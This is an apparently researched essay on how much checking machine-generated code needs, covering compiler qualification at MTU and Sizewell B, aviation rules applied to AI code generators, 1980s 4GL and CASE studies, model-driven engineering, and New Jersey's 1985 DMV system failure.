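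MTU qualifies a tool by combining evidence of orderly development, a good record in use, and tests. By contrast, Bedin França and colleagues say that for highly critical flight software, a tool's good record is not an acceptable argument.

MTU's old compiler had such a record, but new bugs still turned up occasionally. Engineers had to assess each one and eventually change both the program and the checklists for reviewing source code, so reviewers were in effect looking for constructs that the compiler was known to mistranslate. MTU also kept optimisation off, partly to preserve traceability.

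MTU replaced this compiler with CompCert and qualified the whole chain in three steps. Conventional tests covered the preprocessor, which prepares the C text for the compiler. CompCert's proof covered the main compilation. Another tool then compared the executable with the assembly code CompCert had produced. The computed worst-case load on the processor fell by about 28 percent. MTU still had to test the software in a simulator before running it on a real engine.

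An older precedent for comparing source with installed code is Sizewell B, a pressurised water reactor in Suffolk, England. Its primary protection system, which shuts the reactor down when conditions reach safety limits, runs on computers. The UK Parliament's *Sizewell B* records a minister's 1991 answer that the nuclear inspectorate would not consent to the use of the system's software until the operator, Nuclear Electric, had made an acceptable safety case.

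Ward (1993), in *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell ‘B’ Primary Protection*, describes analysing the software without running it. Pavey and Winsborrow (1993) of Nuclear Electric, in *Demonstrating Equivalence of Source Code and PROM Contents*, address whether the source code matches the contents of the memory chips (PROMs) that hold the program in the plant.

Comparing the source with the code in the chips covers the compiler, the linker and the copying of the program into the chips, so nobody has to assume that any of these worked properly. The seL4 researchers made a similar comparison twenty years later, but they used the executable file rather than the code in the chips.

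The Sizewell B reactor has a secondary protection system that does not use computers, so a software error that escaped every check would not by itself leave the plant unprotected.

### What the rules allow for AI models

Aviation's general rules in force in 2026 do not rule out AI-written code. Both the FAA's guidance and its European equivalent, EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, are based on DO-178C. Under certain conditions, they let companies with established DO-178B processes keep using those processes for new software. A tool's qualification level depends on what its output is for and which checks it replaces, and the table of levels does not distinguish AI models from other programs.

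A model that writes aircraft code can introduce errors into that code, so it belongs in the top row with other code generators. The manufacturer does not have to qualify the model if it verifies the output as thoroughly as it would verify hand-written code. This is the straightforward route, even at Level A. The model then saves time on writing but does not reduce the required checking.

Qualifying the model would be much harder. For Level A, it would have to be qualified at the strictest tool level, which calls for requirements for the tool and evidence that it meets them. SCADE diagrams have a defined meaning, so Airbus could state exactly what C code its generator should produce. Nobody can do the same for every request an engineer might write in English. A manufacturer that buys access to a model also knows little about how it was developed, the same problem that stopped Airbus from qualifying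 an ordinary C compiler. The manufacturer couldn't rely on fixed patterns instead, because a model may answer the same request with different code on different days.

A more realistic option is to let an unqualified model write the code and qualify a tool that checks it, as Denney and Fischer proposed for conventional generators. The applicant would need evidence about the checker, and the model's inner workings would matter much less. But a checker needs a precise specification to compare the code with, which people would have to write or at least review.

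Under the table, an AI model that reviews Level A code instead of writing it would need only tool level 4 if it replaced other checks, or level 5 if it did not, because a reviewer can miss an error but cannot introduce one. This is reasonable when a person or a qualified generator wrote the code. If a similar model wrote it, both models may well misread a requirement in the same way, and the less strict level would be hard to justify.

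The latest issue of the British Office for Nuclear Regulation's guide to computer-based safety systems, ONR (2023), has no technical changes from the previous one. The next major review is scheduled for December 2026.

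## Controlled comparisons of 4GLs and CASE tools with hand coding

Most buyers of 4GLs and CASE tools in the 1980s wrote business software, and no regulator told them how much of it to check. Researchers can test whether a tool reduces checking by building the same system with and without it, then recording the errors in each version and the time people spend finding them. Several researchers did build the same system twice, but they mostly measured development time, program length and running speed. Harel and McLean (1985) also studied productivity, in *The Effects of Using a Nonprocedural Computer Language on Programmer Productivity*.

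### 4GLs against COBOL

Misra and Jalics (1988), in *Third-generation versus fourth-generation software development*, solved one problem in COBOL and with two 4GL products, dBase III and PC/Focus. The 4GL programs were 29 to 39 percent shorter than the COBOL program but ran much more slowly. Compared with COBOL, development took 15 percent less time with dBase III and 90 percent more with PC/Focus.

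Two critics objected in the same journal later that year. Mresse (1988), in *Comments, with reply, on 'Third-generation versus fourth-generation software development'*, questioned the experimental setup and the conclusion that nobody needed 4GLs. Misra and Jalics replied that they had not drawn that conclusion. They had argued only that a label does not make a product a 4GL, and they proposed a condition that any real 4GL would have to meet. The definition can affect the result, because if researchers exclude products that save no effort, the remaining 4GLs will look good in any comparison.

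The other critic, Sheidler, worked for Information Builders, which made PC/Focus. Misra and Jalics had written that one application needed a roundabout solution in that product. Sheidler (1988), in *Comments, with reply on 'Third-generation versus fourth-generation software development'*, offered a 31-line solution. Misra and Jalics replied that they had implemented it and it did not work. Neither side was neutral, but if Misra and Jalics were right, an expert on the product had published a solution without noticing that it failed.

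*An experimental analysis of the performance of fourth generation tools on PCs* (Matos and Jalics, 1989) examined only running speed. Matos and Jalics wrote 13 small functions, such as finding and updating records, in several 4GLs and in COBOL. In comparisons from this period, 4GL programs ran from six times faster than COBOL to 174 times slower. At the slow end, a test that takes a minute in COBOL would take almost three hours, so a tester would probably run fewer tests.

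The most detailed comparison is a master's thesis from Massey University in New Zealand, *A comparative case study of Programming language Expansion Ratios* (Lim, 1989). Lim built an inventory and purchasing system of 24 programs three times from one design, once in COBOL and once in each of two 4GLs. Lim did not know the 4GLs well and so built a prototype in each before starting the final version.

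| | Advanced Revelation (4GL) | Informix (4GL) | COBOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of source code | 1,328 | 2,250 | 5,406 |
| Hours on the prototype | 160 | 110 | none |
| Hours on the final version | 61 | 130 | 116 |

The final Advanced Revelation version took about half as long as the COBOL one. The Informix version took longer than COBOL, although it had less than half as many lines. With prototype time included, both 4GLs took about twice as long as COBOL. That total overstates the time the 4GLs required, since part of the prototype time went into learning the language, but the final versions also benefited from this practice.

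Lim wrote about 47 lines an hour in COBOL, 22 in Advanced Revelation and 17 in Informix. According to the consultant Clarke, commentators on earlier languages thought that programmers wrote about the same number of lines a day in any language. If Lim had done so, a program a quarter as long would have taken a quarter of the work.

Testing was one reason Informix was slow. Lim had to compile and link related modules together before testing the logic of any one of them. Any change to the structure of the database meant rebuilding it, which destroyed the test data. The COBOL product came with Animator, a tool that showed the source as the program ran and let Lim stop the program to inspect values. In this case, the testing tools supplied with a language affected the work of checking at least as much as the language's generation did. But Lim's time log does not separate testing from coding, and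 Lim acknowledged that the testing was not thorough.

### Comparing a real project with an estimate

Verner and Tate (1988), in *Estimating size and effort in fourth-generation development*, were sceptical of the massive savings claimed for 4GLs. They recorded the effort at each stage of building an information system for a New Zealand correspondence school. Such records can show which stages take the most work, but Verner and Tate built the system only in a 4GL. A fourfold to fivefold saving in effort later reported in the literature seems to come from this project, and if so, the COBOL figure was an estimate.

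Lim's figures show how misleading an estimate can be. Before starting, Lim used a published ratio of lines to function points to predict that the COBOL version would have 10,175 lines, but it had only 5,406. If Lim had built only the Advanced Revelation version and relied on the prediction, the COBOL version would have seemed 7.7 times as long as the 4GL program instead of 4.1 times.

The estimate of effort was even further off. COCOMO, a standard formula for predicting the cost of software, gave 16.5 person-months for coding and testing the COBOL version, but Lim took 0.8. Much of the gap arose because the formula assumes a finished product with full testing and documentation. Comparing the estimate with the 1.4 months Lim spent on the Advanced Revelation version, including the prototype, would suggest that the 4GL cut effort nearly twelvefold, even though the COBOL version took less time.

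Claims about CASE tools had the same weakness. Granger and Pick (1991) complained in *Computer-Aided Software Engineering's Impact on the Software Development Process* that people often compared the actual time with a tool to the estimated time without one. Their experiment compared actual times for both.

### Student teams with a CASE tool

Their participants were students on a software engineering course at the University of Cincinnati. Eleven teams, all but one with three members, had ten weeks to write a "pretty printer", a program that rearranges the text of a Pascal program to make it easier to read. Seven teams did this in spring 1989 without a CASE tool. Four did it that autumn with Excelerator, the most widely used CASE product of the time.

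Excelerator helped only with the design, and every team wrote its Pascal by hand, so the experiment provides no evidence about checking generated code. It does provide evidence about checking designs, because the spring teams had to check by hand that their diagrams and data definitions agreed, while the autumn teams had an integrated tool for this.

| Average per team | Without Excelerator | With Excelerator |
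|---|---|---|
| Reported hours on design | 82 | 50 |
| Reported hours on coding and debugging | 123 | 24 |
| Compilations | 3,913 | 1,653 |
| Program runs | 1,023 | 536 |
| Lines of Pascal | 1,751 | 1,438 |

The reported hours, which come from logs that the students kept, are doubtful. Coding and debugging time fell by 81 percent according to the logs, but the computer recorded only 22 percent less time logged on. The difference in reported coding hours could also easily be due to chance (p = 0.16). The evidence is better for the number of runs (p = 0.02), which the computer counted.

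The number of program runs is the closest thing to a measure of checking in this experiment, since programmers run an unfinished program mainly to see whether it works. The Excelerator teams ran theirs half as often, which may have been because they had fewer errors to track down or because they tested less. The quality of the programs favours the first explanation. A student who did not know which teams had used the tool scored each program on 24 requirements. The Excelerator programs earned between 44 and 75 percent of the possible points. Three of the others earned about 33 percent, and the other four crashed and got no points.

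However, one fault that crashes the program costs a team every point, even if the rest of the code is good, so these scores do not count errors. The crashes are also weaker evidence than they look. If four of the eleven teams were bound to crash whatever tool they used, all four would be among the seven spring teams about one time in nine. When Granger and Pick compared only the programs that ran, the Excelerator teams still did better (p = 0.045), but that comparison has four teams against three.

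The two groups also took the course in different terms. Granger and Pick thought the instructor's teaching would have improved only marginally by autumn, but an instructor who has just seen four of seven programs crash may well warn the next class more about crashes.

### Errors in short descriptions

Welty and Stemple (1981), in *Human Factors Comparison of a Procedural and a Nonprocedural Query Language*, compared people's ability to write correct queries in SQL, where users describe the data they want, and in TABLET, a more procedural language where they set out more of the steps. The languages were otherwise very similar. People wrote moderate and difficult queries more accurately in TABLET.

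An invented example suggests why. Suppose a manager wants a list of the departments where everyone earns more than 20,000. A user might write this in SQL:

`SELECT DEPT FROM STAFF WHERE SALARY > 20000`

The query reads much like the question, but it lists every department where at least one person earns that much. Someone writing out the steps would have to decide what to do after finding the first well-paid employee in a department, and might then realise that the program has to check the others. Programmers using a language that leaves out the steps have fewer such chances to notice a mistake.

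Welty and Stemple studied single queries, not whole systems. Misra and Jalics compared effort, length and speed, and Lim compared length and effort. Granger and Pick recorded crashes and unmet requirements, but they counted debugging and coding hours together. These experiments give some evidence that the tools could save programming time, but almost none on whether the work of checking code shrank, shifted or disappeared.

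### Does shorter source mean less to review?

Program length is the only measure in these studies that might indicate how much work a review would take, since a reviewer has to read every line. At the pace Michael Fagan recommended for inspections, a team of four would need about 317 working hours to read Lim's COBOL version and 78 to read the Advanced Revelation one. Reading the COBOL would take almost three times as long as Lim took to write it, so whether the code gets reviewed at all could depend on the program's length.

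But part of the difference in length came from how Lim counted. The COBOL product had a screen-drawing tool that put its generated data descriptions into the program, and Lim counted those lines. The 4GLs hid the equivalent code. In Advanced Revelation, Lim counted a group of settings for a field on a form as one line. A reviewer who checked each of those settings would read far fewer lines an hour than Fagan's pace allows.

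The 4GL also shortened the simplest programs by the largest proportion. Three programs that only looked up and displayed records took 27 lines in Advanced Revelation and 419 in COBOL. Lim fitted a formula to all the programs. By that formula, a program with 10 lines of Advanced Revelation would need about 129 lines of COBOL, and one with 100 lines would need about 283, so the ratio falls from 13 to less than 3. Complicated processing still needed step-by-step code, where a reviewer is most likely to find a serious mistake. Cutting the source by three quarters therefore probably cuts the work of review by much less than three quarters.

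The comparison fails altogether when the missing lines did something the reviewer needs to know about. EDP Analyzer (1975), a computing newsletter, listed default options for routine work, such as opening and closing files, among the features of such languages. A reviewer can usually ignore these. But the manual Information Builders' *FOCUS Language* promises more, to take users "a level away from what the computer is doing from moment to moment". Suppose a user of some 4GL writes

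`PRINT AVERAGE SALARY BY DEPARTMENT`

and a department has three employees. One earns 30,000, another earns 40,000, and the third has just joined and has no salary on file yet. If the product leaves out missing values, the average is 35,000. If it treats them as zero, the average is 23,333. The request is the same in both cases. In a COBOL program, the reviewer could see whether the new employee adds one to the number that the program divides by.

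A reviewer who knows the product's rule can still check the short version faster, and has to learn the rule only once if it is always the same. But if the rule depends on a setting, on how the file stores blanks or on the version of the product, the reviewer has to look those up for every program, and the source contains no reminder to do so.

Some of a program's behaviour may not be in its text. In Advanced Revelation, a programmer could attach a process to a key, or to a data entry window so that it ran before, during or after the user filled the window in. A reviewer of a printout of the program's procedural code could miss these processes. Such dependence on the product is normal in business programming. Shape of Code's *Small business programs* (2024) describes typical programs of 50 to 100 lines that leave the complicated work to a much larger package.

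### Small tasks and few programmers

Lim designed, wrote and tested every program alone. Lim would probably have remembered recently attaching a process to a window, so the hidden behaviour that would trouble a reviewer caused Lim little difficulty. Lim also built the three versions one after another, and the later ones must have been easier to build whatever the language.

With only four teams using Excelerator, one very good programmer could have changed the average noticeably. The size of this effect is hard to estimate. Dickey argued in *Programmer Variability* that researchers had been misquoting a well-known 1960s experiment on the subject, which had only 12 experienced programmers and was meant to compare two ways of using a computer.

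The students were new to CASE tools and to formal design methods. The experiment therefore cannot show whether experienced analysts would have gained less from Excelerator, because they would have made fewer mistakes when checking a design by hand, or more, because they would have learned the tool faster.

The tasks were also small and short-lived. The pretty printers averaged under 2,000 lines, and the students handed them in after ten weeks. Nobody had to change one three years later, after its author had left and the vendor had released a new version of the tool, so the tasks did not test whether a company's staff could still check a program from the 4GL source or the diagrams alone. Companies' own records cover larger systems over longer periods. Tech Monitor reported that the consultancy Butler Cox, using three years of data from its members, found that 4GLs and similar tools were often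 associated with lower productivity and poorer technical quality.

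## Project records and surveys on CASE tools and code generators

Butler Cox ran a measurement service called PEP for companies that developed their own business software. Members sent in the size, effort, duration and error counts of their projects, and the consultants compared them. Woodward's *Trends in Systems Development Among PEP Members* (1989) analysed the first 344 projects. For most kinds of tool, projects that used the tool had lower productivity and more errors. But Woodward was more favourable to 4GLs than the trade press account suggests, and advised members to persist with them.

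By August 1991 the database held 862 projects. *The Benefits of CASE* (Jones, 1991) compared 320 that reported using CASE tools with 507 that did not. The CASE projects had about 10 percent fewer errors, both in testing and in the first month of operation, but delivered nearly 10 percent less function for each month of effort. The extra effort seems to have gone into design, where effort rose by almost 25 percent. Some of that may have been useful checking, but not all of it. Staff at Extel Finance, a financial information service, were tempted to revise their designs endlessly when they used the tool, so they went back to sketching on a whiteboard first.

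Most of these tools helped people plan, draw or edit. Only 30 projects used code generators such as Telon, which produced COBOL. Those projects delivered at least 55 percent more function per month of effort, with 35 percent fewer errors per function point in both testing and use, but they had more errors per line of code.

### The same errors counted two ways

The two results are consistent because the code-generator projects had more function per line than the projects without CASE tools. Both groups averaged about 28,000 lines, but the code-generator projects averaged 681 function points, which Jones gives as 94 percent more. The other projects must therefore have averaged about 351.

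Suppose the projects without CASE tools had one error per thousand lines in testing, which is close to the rates Woodward reported. The rest follows from Jones's percentages:

| Average project | No CASE tools | Code generator |
|---|---|---|
| Function points | 351 | 681 |
| Lines of code | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| Errors in testing | 28 | 35 |
| Errors per 100 function points | 8.0 | 5.1 |
| Errors per 1,000 lines | 1.0 | 1.25 |

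The increase in errors per line does not depend on the assumed starting rate. A code-generator project has 1.94 times as much function in the same number of lines and 0.65 times as many errors per function point, so it has 1.94 × 0.65 = 1.26 times as many errors per line.

Jones thought the extra errors per line came from poorly trained staff, misread specifications and mistakes in linking modules together. Those may have been the causes, but errors per line would probably have risen anyway, because a generator takes over the routine lines that programmers seldom get wrong and leaves them to write the lines that require a decision.

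The figure per function point is the better guide for a manager who wants to know how much checking a system needs. To deliver 100 function points, the projects without CASE tools needed about 8,000 lines and left 8 errors to find in testing, while the code-generator projects needed about 4,100 lines and left 5 errors. If we treat lines as statements, a team of four inspecting at Michael Fagan's pace would need about 240 person-hours to read the code from the code-generator projects, down from about 470 for the projects without CASE tools.

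The number of errors per line matters to reviewers, who would encounter an error every 800 lines instead of every 1,000. An hour of review would therefore be worth slightly more than before. A company that stopped reviewing code because it had adopted a generator would be doing so just when each page had become more likely to contain a mistake.

All this assumes that the team reads the code its programmers wrote. By Butler Cox's conversion factors, one line of Telon was equivalent to seven lines of COBOL, so a team that read the generated COBOL instead would have saved little or no reading.

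### How far to trust the 35 percent

Only 14 of the 30 code-generator projects had error data. The calculation above therefore combines the average size of all 30 projects with the error rates of 14, and those 14 projects may have been larger or smaller than the rest. Companies that count their errors may also be more careful in other ways, although this applies to both sides of the comparison.

The function points are a more serious problem. Woodward explains that many members never counted them, so Butler Cox estimated them by multiplying the lines of code by a fixed factor for each language. A thousand lines counted as 10 function points in COBOL, 60 in APS (another code generator) and 70 in Telon. If Jones's figures rest on the same method, part of the code generators' advantage comes from these factors rather than from the projects themselves. If the code-generator projects delivered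 an average of 443 function points instead of 681, they had no fewer errors per function point than the others.

Butler Cox's 1989 definition of an error, which counted a mistake only if the code departed from its specification, may also have favoured generators. Under this definition, it is an error if a COBOL programmer reverses a credit check, but not if an analyst reverses it in the diagram from which a tool generates the code. The more work a tool moves from coding into descriptions such as this diagram, the more mistakes the definition leaves out.

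The companies also chose which projects would use a generator. Routine screens and reports suit such tools well and are probably easier to get right by any method. Woodward's analysis shows how easily the mix of projects in a group can make its error rate misleading. Projects on IBM-compatible mainframes had very low error rates, which Woodward thought was probably because over 60 percent of them were for banks. In another group, which used tools for editing and managing code, the error rate in the first month was 140 percent above average, and Woodward traced this to a single member. One unusual company could easily have the same effect on a group of 14 projects.

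Some 70 percent of the members in Butler Cox's survey reported smaller benefits from CASE tools than they had expected. Butler Cox sold measurement and advice, so it had an interest in concluding that companies should measure more and prepare carefully before buying the tools. But it had no reason to overstate the tools' benefits, so its finding is more credible than the tenfold gains that vendors claimed.

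An improvement is plausible, and the fall in errors found after delivery supports it. If the teams had simply tested less, they would have found fewer errors in testing and their users would have found more. The size of the improvement is much less certain than the figure of 35 percent suggests.

### What reading the code achieved

Woodward also looked at formal walkthroughs, a category of group review that included inspections like Fagan's. The roughly 16 percent of projects that used them had around 35 percent fewer errors in testing than other projects of their size, and 10 percent fewer in the first month of operation. No other technique in the analysis gave consistently lower error rates.

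The match with the 35 percent for code generators is a coincidence, because Woodward measured errors per line. The code-generator projects had about a quarter more errors per line than projects without CASE tools. The walkthrough projects were also slightly more productive than average, so the time spent in meetings did not obviously slow them down.

The smaller gain after delivery suggests that testing would have caught many of the errors the walkthroughs removed. Removing those errors in walkthroughs saved the testers work but made little difference to users. The remaining 10 percent is the benefit users would notice, and it came from an inexpensive technique that worked in any language.

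Careful companies may be more likely to hold walkthroughs, so self-selection affects this result too. A fairer test would compare code-generator projects with and without walkthroughs, but 14 projects would be too few to split into two groups.

At least one large member, the insurance company Sun Alliance, decided to improve its checking before it bought more tools. It had 500 development staff and had made limited use of two CASE products. It put off choosing tools until it had measurement, inspections and training for managers in place.

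### Hitachi's test records

Hitachi kept more detailed records of where its programmers found faults. From the early 1980s it developed a CASE tool called EAGLE, which assembled COBOL programs from standard outlines and ready-made parts. To update a file, a programmer chose an outline that already opened the file, found the record, changed it and closed the file. The programmer then wrote the few steps specific to that program.

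Tsuda, Ishikawa and colleagues (2006) report in *Effectiveness of an Integrated CASE Tool for Productivity and Quality of Software* that, in two sets of programs for local government offices, the share of code generated by the EAGLE tool rose from 60 percent with its first version to 81 percent with its second. The share was 98 percent for batch programs that print reports but only 73 percent for those that check incoming data. Programmers therefore still had to write over a quarter of the code in the checking programs, where misunderstandings are most likely because the checks depend more on the rules of the particular office.

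Tsuda and colleagues also compared two projects by the same development group, each of about 10,000 lines and half generated. In one, the programmers designed their own test cases. In the other, EAGLE supplied standard ones. The figures are faults per thousand lines:

| | Programmers' own test cases | Standard test cases |
|---|---|---|
| Found when testing single programs | 3.7 | 4.8 |
| Found when testing programs together | 2.9 | 2.2 |
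| Total | 6.6 | 7.0 |

The standard test cases helped programmers find more faults early, while each program was still on its own and the cause was easier to trace, but they did not reduce the number of faults. This moved checking to an earlier stage and shifted part of it from the programmer to the tool. Tsuda and colleagues acknowledge that, with only one project of each kind, the difference could be due to chance.

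They also believed that most of the faults were in the handwritten code, since Hitachi had already tested the standard parts thoroughly. If all of them were, the handwritten half of each project had 13 or 14 faults per thousand lines, twice the published figure. Hitachi's figures are not comparable with Butler Cox's, because Butler Cox counted source lines, which makes a code generator look worse per line, while Hitachi included the generated lines, which makes EAGLE look better.

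EAGLE reduced the work of testing programs much less than the work of writing them. Hitachi timed 90 new employees, most of them without a computing degree, as they learned to write programs of 400 to 600 lines with the tool. Between their first program and their tenth, the time they spent coding and designing test cases fell sharply. The time they spent running tests hardly fell, and it made up a large part of the total. EAGLE did not generate complete test data or commands, so the trainees had to add their own, and when they made a mistake in a command they had to rerun the test.

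These figures compare one version of EAGLE with another, or one way of testing with another, but none compares EAGLE with ordinary programming. Most of the people who reported them worked for Hitachi or a Hitachi company.

### Surveys of CASE users

*Evaluation of the Efficiency and Fault Density of Software Generated by Code* (Schreur, 1993) describes a plan at NASA to develop a piece of flight software of at least 2,000 lines, both with CASE tools that generated code and by standard methods, and to compare the faults. The comparison was worth making because a program that combines many of the tools' ready-made blocks might fail through their interactions, even though the blocks themselves were reputedly very reliable. By the end of the summer, NASA had received neither the software project nor one of the two tools, and the report contains no results.

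Most other researchers asked people for their opinions. Coupe and Onodu (1996), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Impact of Case on Developer Productivity*, sent questionnaires to software developers in UK organisations. The developers reported higher productivity and more reliable and accurate software, though it sometimes ran less efficiently. Those who reported higher productivity also tended to report higher quality. Coupe and Onodu took this as a sign that teams were not sacrificing one for the other, but it may also mean that developers who liked a tool rated it highly on everything.

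In *Software quality and CASE tools*, Low (1999) examined code generators and tools that cover the whole of development. Systems built with them seemed more reliable, easier to maintain and easier to move to other machines than conventional ones, but how much they improved depended on the product. This agrees with the comparisons of 4GLs with COBOL, where one product saved time and another wasted it, so an average for all CASE tools is of little use to a company about to buy one.

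The most thorough study, *The effective use of automated application development tools* (Guinan, Cooprider and Sawyer, 1997), followed projects under way at 15 large North American companies through four years of visits, surveys and interviews. It measured user satisfaction, managers' opinions, labour cost per function point, and delay. Use of CASE tools had no direct effect on user satisfaction or labour cost, but teams that used building and testing tools more tended to finish later.

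Guinan and colleagues called the tools a "magnifier". Teams that used them with well-defined methods did about 50 percent better. The tools seemed to add to the confusion in teams that worked informally, although this trend was not statistically significant. Jones had likewise described CASE as multiplying benefits instead of producing them. If so, a simple comparison of projects with and without a tool partly measures how good the teams already were.

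Guinan and colleagues did not count defects, so even this careful study cannot show whether there was less to check. They also began with more than 100 projects but analysed only the 57 that were completed, so the results would miss any project failures that a tool helped to cause.

At the end of the 1990s, published research supported modest productivity gains from CASE tools, often of around 10 percent. The tools' effect on quality was still unclear, and many companies had stopped using the ones they had bought. American companies used CASE tools much more for drawing up and analysing designs than for testing.

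### Models in place of diagrams

The idea returned after 2000 under the name model-driven engineering. Developers describe a system in precise models, such as a diagram of the states a telephone call can be in and the events that move it from one to the next. Generators then produce much of the code from these models.

Motorola, which made telephone equipment, had worked this way for over 15 years. Baker, Loh and Weil described the company's experience in *Model-Driven Engineering in a Large Industrial Context* (2005), and Mohagheghi and Dehlen collected its main figures in *Where is the Proof?* Motorola thought that generators could produce 65 to 96 percent of the code, depending on its type, and was satisfied that they introduced no defects. It reported 1.2 to 4 times fewer defects overall. Simulating the models before any code existed caught about 30 percent more defects than the most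 rigorous inspections.

Motorola also gave figures for review itself, which almost nobody else did. It needed fewer inspections than before, and inspection speed rose from 100 source lines an hour to between 300 and 1,000. At those rates, inspecting 10,000 lines would take between 10 and 33 hours instead of 100.

The old pace is close to the one Fagan recommended for code. The new one would be recklessly fast if the inspectors were reading ordinary code line by line. They probably read models instead, which the company converted into equivalent lines of code, as it did in its productivity figures. If so, review took less work because the inspectors read less text for each function and left the translation into code to the generator.

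These are Motorola's own estimates, made without a common baseline. Its staff were also enthusiasts. In *Experiences in Deploying Model-driven Engineering*, Weigert, Weil and colleagues write that the approach "dramatically increased" quality and reliability, and give part of the credit to a powerful generator designed for telecommunications. Motorola was not a typical company, because it had its own generator and a team to support it.

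Mohagheghi and Dehlen found only 25 papers on industrial use between 2000 and mid-2007. Twenty of these described single projects, and only two of those, both from Motorola, gave any figures. They warn that companies are more likely to publish successes than failures. The few direct comparisons measured mostly productivity, and their results conflicted. One company worked 24 percent faster with models and another 27 percent slower. In an experiment at WesternGeco, an oil and gas exploration company, only 8 of the 24 developers finished, because the tools had problems and the tasks were difficult.

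Thales, which makes air traffic systems, estimated a gain of 5 to 25 percent by assuming that one kind of error, a mismatch between two parts of a system, could no longer occur. This is a reasonable way to predict a reduction in checking, but confirming it would require counting the mismatches before and after.

### Whether developers read or changed the generated code

Larger surveys followed. *Empirical assessment of MDE in industry* (Hutchinson, Whittle and colleagues, 2011) reported the first results of a year of questionnaires and interviews about model-driven engineering (MDE). According to *Increasing productivity and maintainability through MDE* (2012), a post on the blog of the software vendor LieberLieber, over 250 people judged whether various modelling tasks had made their projects more productive and easier to maintain. Their answers are opinions, mostly from people who had chosen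 to work with models.

Whittle, Hutchinson and Rouncefield later drew on 450 replies and interviews with 22 practitioners for *The State of Practice in Model-Driven Engineering*. Most companies seemed to gain 20 to 30 percent in productivity, though individual reports ranged from a 27 percent loss to an 800 percent gain. The interviews also include two cases showing what happened to the generated code.

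In the first case, code had to be certified for use in government information systems. The commercial generators had produced inefficient code that was hard to read, and the cost of certification rose eightfold. The work of checking grew because the rules required people to examine code that had not been written for human readers.

An increase like this in certification costs can exceed the savings on development. Suppose a system originally costs £100,000, of which £5,000 is for certification. A productivity gain of 25 percent cuts the other £95,000 to £76,000, but certification now costs £40,000, so the total rises to £116,000. Whittle and colleagues point out that a company may not notice such a loss, because it occurs in a different department from the gain.

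In the second case, managers required developers to use a commercial tool that did not fit the way they worked. Under pressure to deliver, the developers altered the tool, changed the generated code by hand and bypassed the tool when they had to. They must have read at least the generated code they changed, though presumably to make the program work rather than to review it.

Two cases cannot show what most developers did. Mohagheghi and Dehlen cite Staron, who found that companies still did much of their analysis and evaluation on the code, partly because existing methods did not treat models as the main product. This suggests that many developers still looked at generated code, though how often they read it thoroughly enough to find errors is unknown.

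Whittle and colleagues found that companies often wrote small modelling languages for a single purpose, sometimes with a generator, in as little as two weeks. Such a generator may have only a dozen users, so they can't rely on one another to find its bugs as GCC's users can. Until the generator has a good set of tests, reading a sample of its output is one of the few ways to find its mistakes.

### "Do not edit"

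Changing generated code by hand causes the same trouble that patching object code once did. Suppose a developer finds that an order system refuses customers whose balance exactly equals their credit limit. The quickest correction is to change one symbol in the generated program. The system now works, but the model still contains the error. The next time anyone changes the model and runs the generator, the new program overwrites the correction and the fault comes back. Schreur listed consistent regeneration of the whole program as an advantage of CASE tools because it makes patches unnecessary, but that is true only if everyone makes their corrections in the model.

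Many generators therefore now put a warning at the top of each file they produce. In the programming language Go, it has a standard form that other tools can recognise:

`// Code generated by toolname; DO NOT EDIT.`

Code review websites use such marks. On GitHub, a project can list certain files as generated, and the site then hides changes to those files unless the reviewer asks to see them. A three-line change to a description may alter 2,000 lines of output, and without this feature the reviewer would have to look for the three lines among the 2,000.

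Hiding generated files makes it easy to leave them unread. For a well-tested generator, this is usually as sensible as not reading object code. But a file marked as generated appears as the same collapsed line whether it comes from a tool with thousands of users or from one that a colleague finished last week, so reviewers can't tell from the mark how good the generator is.

The mark also does not prove that the file came from the generator. Someone may have edited it by hand despite the warning, by mistake or to insert something harmful, and the site will hide that change too. Projects can guard against this by automatically rerunning the generator for every proposed change and rejecting the change if the new output differs from the file. The check takes a few seconds of computer time and requires no reading, but it works only if the project has kept the description and the generator always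 produces exactly the same text from it.

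## Failures and audits of generated and user-built systems

Investigations of failures often show who checked a particular system, which surveys and project averages seldom do. In the first half of 1985, New Jersey's Division of Motor Vehicles installed a new computer system for driving licences and vehicle registrations. The accounting firm Price Waterhouse had built it in Ideal, a 4GL sold by Applied Data Research (ADR). By October, 1.4 million transactions were waiting to go into the system, and Price Waterhouse was rewriting parts of it in COBOL.

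According to INPUT's *Fourth Generation Languages Update* (1985), a market research report that relied on press coverage, the system was designed to support 1,000 terminals and reply within three to five seconds, but replies took more than five minutes with only 200 terminals connected. It also reports that some drivers could not register their cars and that the state police had to stop citing people for having no registration.

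Robert Kline, the division's acting director, said nobody there had known the system would not work until all of it was in place in July, the Asbury Park Press reported in *Panel votes to subpoena witness in computer probe* (1985). If so, nobody had done the basic check of whether the system could carry its load. Five days later, other witnesses gave a different account under oath, recorded in the New Jersey Assembly Law, Public Safety and Defense Committee's *Public Hearing on DMV Computer System* (1985).

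### The load tests in New Jersey

The first check took place before most of the programming. In the spring of 1984, technicians at the state data centre that would run the system ran benchmark programs in Ideal and found that it used more computer time than other languages for the same task. Robert Meybohm, then the centre's acting director, testified that he warned William Driscoll, the Price Waterhouse partner on the project, in May or June. He said he also warned Kline, then the division's deputy director. He did not put the warning to Driscoll in writing.

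Testing a small sample of programs takes little effort and can settle doubts about speed, as it did for FORTRAN's first users. Here the results were a clear warning. By Meybohm's account, Driscoll replied that new releases of ADR's software would arrive before the system went live, and that his technical advisers considered Ideal a prudent risk. Despite the measurements of the existing product, they were relying on hoped-for improvements in releases that nobody could yet test.

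The next warning came in the autumn. John Singel, Price Waterhouse's technical adviser on the project, testified that an ADR employee said at a meeting that a large number of terminals might slow the system down. Asked how many, the employee mentioned trouble at about 80 terminals on another job, which used a smaller computer. Nobody there had tried more than 80. About half of New Jersey's programs were already finished, and programmers had started at least another quarter.

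Price Waterhouse took the remark seriously and ran a stress test earlier than it might otherwise have. For these tests, the division's clerks stopped their normal work at three in the afternoon and stayed until eight, while the data centre shut down its usual services. Clerks, technicians and Price Waterhouse staff then entered transactions at the same time. The tests began with 40 terminals and went up to 70, 110 and finally about 150, the most that Price Waterhouse could find people to operate.

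Witnesses disagreed about the results. Singel said the first run was only fair, but the system ran well after the team spread its software over several disks and dealt with network delays. Signing on remained slow, which he thought tolerable because each clerk did it once a day. Meybohm agreed that the system produced correct licences and registrations, but he recalled that fewer than 10 percent of transactions finished within ten seconds, while the data centre aimed for five seconds. He cautioned that he was quoting from memory. Both men had an interest in the matter, since Price Waterhouse had to repair the system and Meybohm's office had lost control of the project in 1983.

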